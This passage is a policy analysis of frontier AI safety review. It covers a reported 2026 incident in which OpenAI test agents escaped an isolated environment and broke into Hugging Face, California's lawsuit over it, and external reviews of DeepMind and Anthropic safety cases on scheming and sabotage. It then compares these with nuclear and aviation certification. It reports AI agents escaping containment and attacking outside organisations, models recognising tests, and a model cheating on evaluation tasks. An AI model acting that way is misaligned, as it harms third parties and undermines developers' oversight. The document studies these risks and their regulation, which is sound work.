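These disputes show some benefit from publishing plans. A small nonprofit found all three problems largely by comparing companies' promises with what those companies released. It couldn't inspect their records or make them accept its reading, so each case ended in competing statements.

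### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased. Agents running on the models escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to allegations in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

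The victim caught this failure, and OpenAI didn't have to report it to the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under S.B. 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

LawAI, a legal research institute, reached a similar conclusion with less certainty. Three of the law's four types of critical incident did not apply. The remaining type covers models that deceive their developers, and excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might not have applied. But for the incident to qualify, someone would still have had to establish that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this revealed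 a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen S.B. 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had opposed the law. OpenAI could have added such monitoring to its own plan without an amendment. By asking for one, it was asking the state to set a minimum for every developer, at least on this point.

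The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. A compliance reviewer who read the monitoring logs every week, under a plan that promised constant oversight, might well have noticed those signs. An annual audit would probably have come too late to prevent the attack. If the plan promised only a "secure" test environment, the reviewer would have had to judge how secure it was, which is a design review.

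### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law, but not S.B. 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models. The public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK reports the same two claims. The state might still use S.B. 53 indirectly, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful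 practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the complaint's opening pages don't mention S.B. 53.

Bonta's decision to sue under two other laws doesn't show that OpenAI complied with S.B. 53. Lawyers choose claims partly for the remedies, and those two laws allow broader ones than the fine available under S.B. 53. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

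The fines in this suit could be smaller or much larger than S.B. 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total could reach billions of dollars.

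The company's promises are still central to the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. This is a compliance argument, whether or not those policies include the published safety plan, and it would be much harder to make if OpenAI had promised nothing. The nuisance claim doesn't require a broken promise, because the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, and a developer could create that harm while fully following its plan.

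Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that's true, even a state that can demand documents has struggled to find out what went wrong, and a reviewer who depended on the company's goodwill would do worse.

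OpenAI rejects the portrayal of it as careless. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the large AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions, and that it would continue to work with Bonta's office. OpenAI had also promised in September to disclose such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reports. It had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

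Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. A judge might therefore hesitate to treat one company's failure as proof of an unusually bad culture, though OpenAI could still have missed weeks of warning signs, as alleged.

Four nonprofit groups have sued five AI developers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's models. The groups challenge the adequacy of the companies' precautions, arguing that they have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. The groups too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, since only the Attorney General can seek fines under S.B. 53.

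No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance. If the nuisance claim reaches trial, a judge will have to consider how secure OpenAI's test environment should have been. The state has no standard for such environments, and the two sides' experts may disagree.

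## Whether an outside reviewer can judge an AI safety design

Several outside groups have reviewed developers' safety arguments in detail, and their work gives some idea of how much an outsider can already judge. Sceptics of substantive review expect experts to disagree about almost every AI system, much as they may disagree about OpenAI's test environment. They argue that the science is young, and that a public body that declared a system safe would be claiming knowledge nobody has.

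### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, for instance that a model is acceptably safe for a company's staff to use. It divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, with an argument for why the evidence is enough. The argument also depends on assumptions, such as that the company tested the same version it will use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and offshore oil and military aviation adopted it later.

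The reviewer then looks for anything that would invalidate a step in the case, which safety engineers call a "defeater". A defeater may be a counterexample that proves a claim false, or a flaw in the evidence that leaves the claim unsupported, even if it is true.

Anthropic made a short argument of this kind in its February 2026 risk report, to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, an outside organization, assessed the argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

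| Part of the case | What Anthropic offered | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field is very low | Agreed, but largely because of other evidence |
| Argument | The model can't fully automate AI research, so the risk is low | A model could greatly speed up AI progress even if humans still chose the direction |
| Evidence | Mainly a survey of 16 staff on whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher | The survey was too small and too crude |
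| Assumption | Automation of AI research is an early sign of automation in other dangerous fields | Probably right, but Anthropic should have argued for it |

The lowest answer the survey allowed was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance within three months. An employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even 16 such answers couldn't show that the risk was very low.

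Five employees at first gave a different answer, but after contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it noted that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when their employer follows up. METR (2026) also objected, in the original version of its review, that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR updated the review because it expected Anthropic to correct this.

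METR judged the evidence inadequate but still agreed with the claim. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

### Six outsiders and a DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. They said a model would need to be very good at acting covertly and have a basic understanding of its own situation to cause such harm, and they used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

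*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people examined this argument. The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce; City St George's, University of London; and SaferAI, the group that scored developers' plans. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total.

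The reviewers worked mainly from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. If the company had a fuller analysis of hazards, the reviewers didn't see it.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. The team then checked what decision the case supported, what system it described and whether each step followed from the last. They made their own list of ways the model might contribute to severe harm, looked for counterexamples and read the sources DeepMind cited. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify using the model.

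Many of the reviewers' concerns were about what the case covered. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the "model" included the tools and memory that staff might give it, or whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release.

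The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's assumption that employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which DeepMind inferred that a model would need exceptional covert skill to do so. They cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone acting covertly. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss is well below their own $1 billion threshold.

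The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. The case included almost nothing about the organisation, such as who could stop a deployment or whether commercial pressure might weaken oversight.

Outside reviewers with very little access found serious gaps in about four person-months. It is less clear that they could have reached a sound verdict on the model. They applied the standards of a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have intended the case as research, and the company may have had some of the missing documents. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, also helped create Assurance 2.0, the review method they were testing, so their finding that it worked isn't fully independent. The reviewers praised DeepMind for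 explaining its reasoning unusually clearly and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

### Their advice on procedure

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers analyse the risks before reading the developer's analysis. Reviewers should also try to show that the system is unsafe, because the people who built the safety case will naturally look for evidence that it is safe.

The developer should state which decision the safety case supports, which version of the model it covers and which parts of the argument are weakest. It should also say what evidence would overturn the conclusion and what changes to the model would make the case out of date. Trusted reviewers should ideally be able to run tests themselves and read the system's logs, with more access when more is at stake. If the developer has to keep some material secret, it should say that the material exists and explain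 its part in the argument.

The team would have preferred several rounds of questions and answers. With these, they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing information and saved much of their time. They also tried weighing the evidence with a formal theory of confirmation, which measures how much more likely a test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This made them think harder about the evidence, but they didn't find the theory's outputs directly useful.

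Six full-time reviewers would need about three weeks to do four person-months of work. One round would fit within the 30 days that the Gottheimer and Lawler bill allows for a federal evaluation, but several rounds probably would not.

### What METR's reviews changed

METR has had much more access to Anthropic than these reviewers had to DeepMind. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on.

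Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. METR asked for details, which led Anthropic to investigate further, find that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revise parts of its report.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, some of them new.

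METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and its revisions led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. METR still had two main objections. It doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch every kind of misbehaviour, and it found little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time. That agreement counts for less because Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 reviews, so the public might never have read a hostile one. However, Anthropic let METR disclose that the reviews were under way, so people might have noticed if one never appeared. Anthropic still had a veto over a lighter review that METR published on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in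 Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked solely from the company's internal report and that Anthropic made no redactions.

Anthropic had by then announced better terms for future work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to close the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

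Outside reviewers can judge more when they have more access, as a separate project shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the company's August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its spring review of the same subject, METR had agreed that Opus 4.6 was below the relevant level and mainly criticised the evidence.

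For a companion report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that the company provided between mid-August and late October. Even with this access, METR's researchers still had some disagreements among themselves, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely they could report their estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

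### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the engineering that makes it useful. In older industries, engineers start the case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and change the design to remove or reduce it. They record this work in a hazard log. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulation generally requires that risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement was worth.

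Developers tend to make AI safety cases at the end of development, when they test a finished model and argue that the results justify its release. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. Similarly, a developer can keep dangerous biology out of a model's training data only before training the model. A reviewer who arrives just before release can check the filters on the model's answers, but changing the training data at that point would require expensive retraining.

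A safety case written late can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision somebody has already made. British investigators found much the same fault in the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire in flight in 2006.

Frontier AI developers and their reviewers also have no established standards comparable to ISO 26262, the international standard from which a carmaker can derive many of its safety requirements. A reviewer can use ISO 26262 to check whether the carmaker has missed any. Feakins and colleagues add that if AI developers don't adopt the methods other industries use, those industries' experience gives little reason to trust an AI safety case.

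They sketch an example case with two hazards: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that hides misaligned goals. For each, they list measures to take during development, at deployment and afterwards. This would give a reviewer much more to inspect than a set of test scores. But its evidence comes from published research, not from the records of a real product, and a complete list of safeguards still doesn't show that they work. The authors themselves expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. Their critique is a good argument for starting reviews earlier, but it leaves much of the sceptics' objection about measurement unanswered.

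### What tests can't yet establish

A developer needs an upper limit on what a model can do to show that it lacks a dangerous ability, but a test gives only a lower limit. In the invented case, better methods raised the score from 42% to 68%. Anthropic had found that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long programming tasks if someone paid for elaborate extra software, such as a program that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR didn't think this would make Opus 4 dangerous, but a small gap between tested and achievable ability could matter for a model close to a threshold.

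Models can also recognise that they are being tested, and a model's good behaviour in a test it has recognised is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate this more deeply. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR inferred that Anthropic's assessment might have missed other misbehaviour, possibly more serious.

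There is also no agreed limit on risk, but a legislature could set one that every developer must meet, without waiting for better science. DeepMind's researchers write that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that until it does, the developer has to state what its own case covers.

Finally, reviewers lack a record of failures. Barrett and colleagues note that safety engineers typically want the probability of failure to be around one in a billion if a system could cause severe harm. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for once in a billion, about 3 billion. A developer could run many automated trials, but they would have to be independent and closely resemble real use. Barrett and colleagues say that no known method can demonstrate such low rates just by observing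 a system's behaviour, even for conventional software.

### What OpenAI's blueprint leaves unbuilt

These gaps affect legislation too. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a markup for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, goes through the blueprint provision by provision.

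Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. There are none even for measuring how much AI helps with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would have CAISI develop methods later with the companies it evaluates. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. The blueprint doesn't define "severe risk" either, though its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.

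The sceptics could accept nearly all of this, but Khan concludes that the government should build the missing capacity before relying on it. The order matters because OpenAI also wants federal law to override the state laws on frontier safety. If Congress overrode those laws first, they would be gone before anyone could carry out the federal evaluations properly.

### Who has to prove what

A reviewer can find that a developer hasn't shown its model to be safe without proving that the model is dangerous. METR did this with Anthropic's staff survey, and needed to know only that an answer of "less than 50%" can't support a claim of "very low". A reviewer can reject an argument because of one faulty step, but has to trust every step to accept it. Current science therefore supports letting reviewers send back weak cases much better than it supports having them officially certify models as safe.

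Lawmakers still have to decide what happens when reviewers can't tell whether a model is safe. Suppose reviewers examine 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. The evidence clearly shows that 60 are safe and 2 are dangerous. It is inconclusive for the other 38, including 3 dangerous ones.

| Who bears the burden of proof | Models released | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
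| The developer must show that the model is safe | 60 | 0 | 35 |
| The government must show that the model is dangerous | 98 | 3 | 0 |

Holding back 35 safe models may be justified if the 3 dangerous ones could each kill thousands of people, but it may not be if the likely harm is small or the safe models would bring large medical benefits. Better tests would leave fewer models whose safety is uncertain and make the choice easier.

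OpenAI's blueprint puts the burden on the government but gives it no power to block a release. CAISI could only recommend safeguards, and if it missed its deadline, a developer could release its model without penalty. Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when the agency was busy, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She contrasts the blueprint with the framework Anthropic published eight days later, which proposed testing modelled on aviation regulation and would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed the tests.

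Putting the burden on developers has a serious drawback, because a strict enough reviewer could reject every frontier model. Barrett and colleagues hold that a finished safety case should have no unresolved defeaters (objections that could undermine its argument), yet they attribute DeepMind's gaps to the whole field. Requiring a flawless case today would therefore amount to a ban on frontier models.

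METR's reviews suggest a more workable rule. METR grades each issue as minor, significant or critical, and only a critical issue is likely to change its overall conclusion. A regulator could similarly let a model proceed despite minor flaws, as long as the regulator had to explain which step failed and what evidence would fix it.

A government reviewer who has to decide before a model's release would still lack evidence that reassured METR about Opus 4.6. METR said it would have been less confident in its March conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The reviewer could ask for a small, closely monitored release first, but a few weeks without trouble would be weak evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen.

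## How regulators review designs in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil

Nuclear regulators have to judge a new reactor from drawings, calculations and tests of its parts, usually before anyone has built one. They can't let it run for a few weeks to see whether anything goes wrong. Aviation and offshore oil regulators also review designs before use, but they leave more of the work to the companies.

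### Britain's Generic Design Assessment

A company that wants to build a new type of reactor in Britain normally takes it through Generic Design Assessment, a process that dates from 2007. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines safety and security, and the environmental regulators examine pollution and waste. According to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants*, the regulators use the process to decide whether a design is acceptable for use in Great Britain. If they accept the design, the company still needs a site licence before it can build.

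ONR's inspectors use its Safety Assessment Principles, a public set of criteria that includes numerical targets. The chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 per year across a whole site. If the chance is 1 in 10 million or lower, inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements. Between these figures, the company has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

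Inspectors grade their concerns. They raise a Regulatory Query when they need information, a Regulatory Observation when they find a possible shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve, and a Regulatory Issue when a concern is serious enough to prevent approval. If the company resolves every concern that matters at the design stage, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation.

The French companies EDF and Areva submitted their EPR design in 2007. In April 2009, the inspectors raised a Regulatory Issue about its computers. One system ran the plant from day to day and another would shut it down in an emergency, but the two were so closely connected that a single fault might disable both. The inspectors also thought the companies claimed more reliability for the computers than anyone could demonstrate.

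EDF and Areva added a backup safety system that works without computers. They also restricted the links between the two computer systems and lowered their reliability claims. The regulators gave interim approval in December 2011, with 31 issues outstanding, and final approval a year later. EDF is now building two of these reactors at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

The inspectors objected that the plant's safety depended too heavily on software whose reliability nobody could prove, although they hadn't shown that the computers would fail. The companies addressed the objection with a simpler safeguard.

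A later assessment, of the Chinese-designed UK HPR1000, also took about five years and ended in February 2022. *The GDA process*, on the developer's website, gives the same reason for early review as Feakins and colleagues, that changes are easier before construction starts. The regulators assessed the company as well as the reactor. *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design* covers their inspections of the company's management systems alongside the written queries.

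### NuScale before the American regulator

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design before anyone proposes a site for it. NuScale Power applied for certification of a small reactor at the end of 2016. Its plant would hold up to 12 reactor modules in a pool of water. Each module would produce about 50 megawatts of electricity and cool itself by natural circulation, without pumps. In an emergency, five valves would open to let cooling water return to the core.

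NRC staff normally follow a manual called the Standard Review Plan, which sets out what to examine in each chapter of an application and what would be acceptable. The manual was too specific to large reactors to suit NuScale's design, so NRC staff wrote a special version. They sent the company written requests for information and inspected supporting documents in an electronic reading room. A separate body of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), then reviewed both the design and the staff's work.

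| Date | Step in the review |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | NuScale files its application |
| March 2017 | The NRC accepts the application for review |
| April 2018 | Staff finish a preliminary evaluation and a first round of requests |
| July 2019 | Staff finish an evaluation that lists open items |
| December 2019 | Staff finish an evaluation with no open items |
| February 2020 | NuScale records a problem with boron after committee meetings |
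| June 2020 | The committee says it can't yet reach a conclusion on safety |
| July 2020 | The committee supports approval, with three exclusions |
| August 2020 | Staff issue their final safety evaluation |
| February 2023 | The certification takes effect |

The boron problem is the best evidence here for a second layer of review. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear reaction. When the water boils, the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into water with almost none. The committee feared that this water could collect beside the core during an emergency and later flow into it. The reaction might then restart and damage the fuel.

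The staff had closed their last open item on 12 December 2019, according to the NRC's *Review schedule*. The committee's questions became pressing only after that, and NuScale then changed the design. It added holes to the riser, the passage that carries hot water up from the core, and changed the readings that would trigger safety systems. In April, a committee member objected that the revised system needed ten valves to work without fail, according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*.

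ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) concluded that the plant could operate without undue risk to the public. But the design changes protected the reactor from boron-free water only until the emergency valves opened. After that, operators trying to recover from an accident could still push boron-free water into the core. The committee wanted any company that built the plant to develop a safe recovery strategy, backed by stronger technical evidence.

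### Disagreement and unfinished work

Nuclear experts disagreed about NuScale's design even though they understood the physics well. An NRC employee formally objected that the company had missed some of the ways boron could become diluted. Committee members also split over whether to exempt NuScale from a rule on keeping a reactor shut down. Its reactor could restart by itself if a control rod stayed stuck for at least a day or two in unfavourable conditions. Most members accepted the exemption because the power would rise to no more than 2% and operators would have time to respond, but some thought NuScale should have strengthened the design instead.

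The NRC approved NuScale's design but withheld final approval from three parts of it: a shield wall, a gas-monitoring system that might leak, and the steam generator tubes. Any company that wants to build the plant has to settle those questions first. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that the agency's management and the committee agreed on these exclusions, though some members had wanted NuScale to finish the steam generator work before getting any certificate.

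Much of the trouble came from unfinished engineering. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022) reports that NuScale applied before it had finished important tests. Later tests of the emergency valves led to redesigns, and staff had to re-examine some parts of the reactor. The NRC tracked 29 "highly challenging issues" in all. It proposed that NuScale answer each request for information within 30 days, but NuScale asked for 60 and met that limit about 70% of the time.

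NuScale also complained, asking for a formal way to appeal against staff interpretations and a definition of "credible", the word that determines which accidents a designer must plan for. The NRC replied that companies could already take disputes to its senior managers, and that one definition might not suit every design. Nuclear rules therefore leave an important term undefined, as OpenAI's blueprint does with "severe risk", but nuclear reviewers have far more precedent to guide them.

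### What the review cost

NRC staff spent 115,000 hours on the first phase of review alone, according to NuScale. Six completed certifications took between 108,000 and 257,104 hours each, with an average of 179,395, according to the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2023). At the 2022 rate of $290 an hour, the average review would cost about $52 million. This is within the range of roughly $50 million to $75 million that the NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) gave for recent large reactors' fees.

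If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, the average review took about 100 person-years. The six outsiders who examined DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months, or one three-hundredth as much.

The applicant's other costs are much larger than the fees. NuScale told the NRC that developing its application and getting it through review had cost more than half a billion dollars. That figure overstates the cost of regulation, because some of the money paid for engineering that any careful designer would have done. But a small company has to raise all of it before it can sell a reactor.

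The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) took effect on 21 February 2023, more than six years after NuScale applied. NuScale was already moving to a larger version. The NRC accepted that design for review in July 2023 and approved it in May 2025, which it said was ahead of schedule and under budget (NRC, 2025). The second review took 22 months, compared with a 42-month schedule for the first, probably in part because staff already knew much of the design.

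### The push for faster licensing

Six days before that approval, President Trump had ordered the NRC to decide on any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* enforces its deadlines by capping the hourly fees the agency can collect. If the NRC keeps asking questions past the cap, it has to absorb the cost. The NRC finalised the caps in June 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC news* (2026).

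Several other changes followed in 2026:

- In April, an optional set of licensing rules for all types of reactor took effect, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains. NRC officials expect it to bring reviews down to 18 months or less, according to Nuclear Engineering International.
- In October, the NRC let applicants reuse analyses and test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments had authorised. It promised to keep judging safety for itself, FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports.
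- In November, it set strict deadlines for hearings in which outsiders challenge a licence, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
- Later that month, it published a rule that narrows the advisory committee's work. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

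Some of the old procedure looks dispensable. *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2023) examined 13 hearings that the law required even when nobody had challenged the licence. Each added four to seven months, and none overturned the staff's findings, though two led to extra conditions, mainly because of the Fukushima disaster. Burdick, Wagner and Gehin work at a federal laboratory that develops nuclear technology, so they have an interest in faster licensing, but their count is still a good argument against requiring uncontested hearings.

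They also wanted to limit the advisory committee to new or unusual safety issues, and NuScale's experience shows the danger of treating the committee's work as duplication. The new rule would probably still have allowed the boron review, because NuScale's reactor was the first of its kind and the NRC says the rule keeps the committee's attention on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The NRC expects the rule to save $16.1 million in total, less than a third of the average cost of one certification.

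The deadline is a bigger worry, because NuScale recorded the boron problem 35 months after the NRC had accepted its application, almost twice the new 18-month limit. A review that short could catch such a problem only if the committee started much earlier and the design were more complete. The agency is also losing experienced staff. According to FedScoop, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the senior staff who had left would "be replaced by interns and fellows".

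### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An American manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly passengers in a new model. The FAA and the company first agree on which regulations apply. The company then files plans for showing that the design meets them, and provides evidence from analyses, laboratory tests and test flights. The FAA can certify a new version of an old aircraft partly under older rules. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX by amending a certificate from 1967.

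The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, for example, selected employees examine the company's work and make findings on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll. The FAA chooses which questions to review itself. Delegation lets it draw on engineers who know the aircraft well, and it would otherwise need a far larger staff. But these employees may have to report problems to the FAA while working for managers who want the aircraft finished.

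### What the regulator knew about the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail, without any action by the pilots.

Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as acting only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moving the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the agency's key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they hadn't known.

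By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the inspector general. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete system in its documents. Different groups of officials saw separate pieces, so nobody was well placed to see how the pieces combined. The panel thought that if FAA specialists had seen the whole system, they would probably have demanded a closer look at this new use of the stabiliser.

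In September 2020, the House transportation committee's majority staff reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the staff found no sign that they had told the agency.

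Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House report treated this as evidence that the regulations and the system that applied them were flawed. An aircraft could satisfy the rules and still have a fatal flaw, much like the hypothetical AI model that scored 42%.

The FAA's handling of the MAX also shows that a reviewer can have evidence of serious danger and the legal power to act, and still wait too long. After the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem was not fixed. The FAA warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after that analysis.

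Congress responded in December 2020 by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve each of a manufacturer's employees who act on the agency's behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The agency can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

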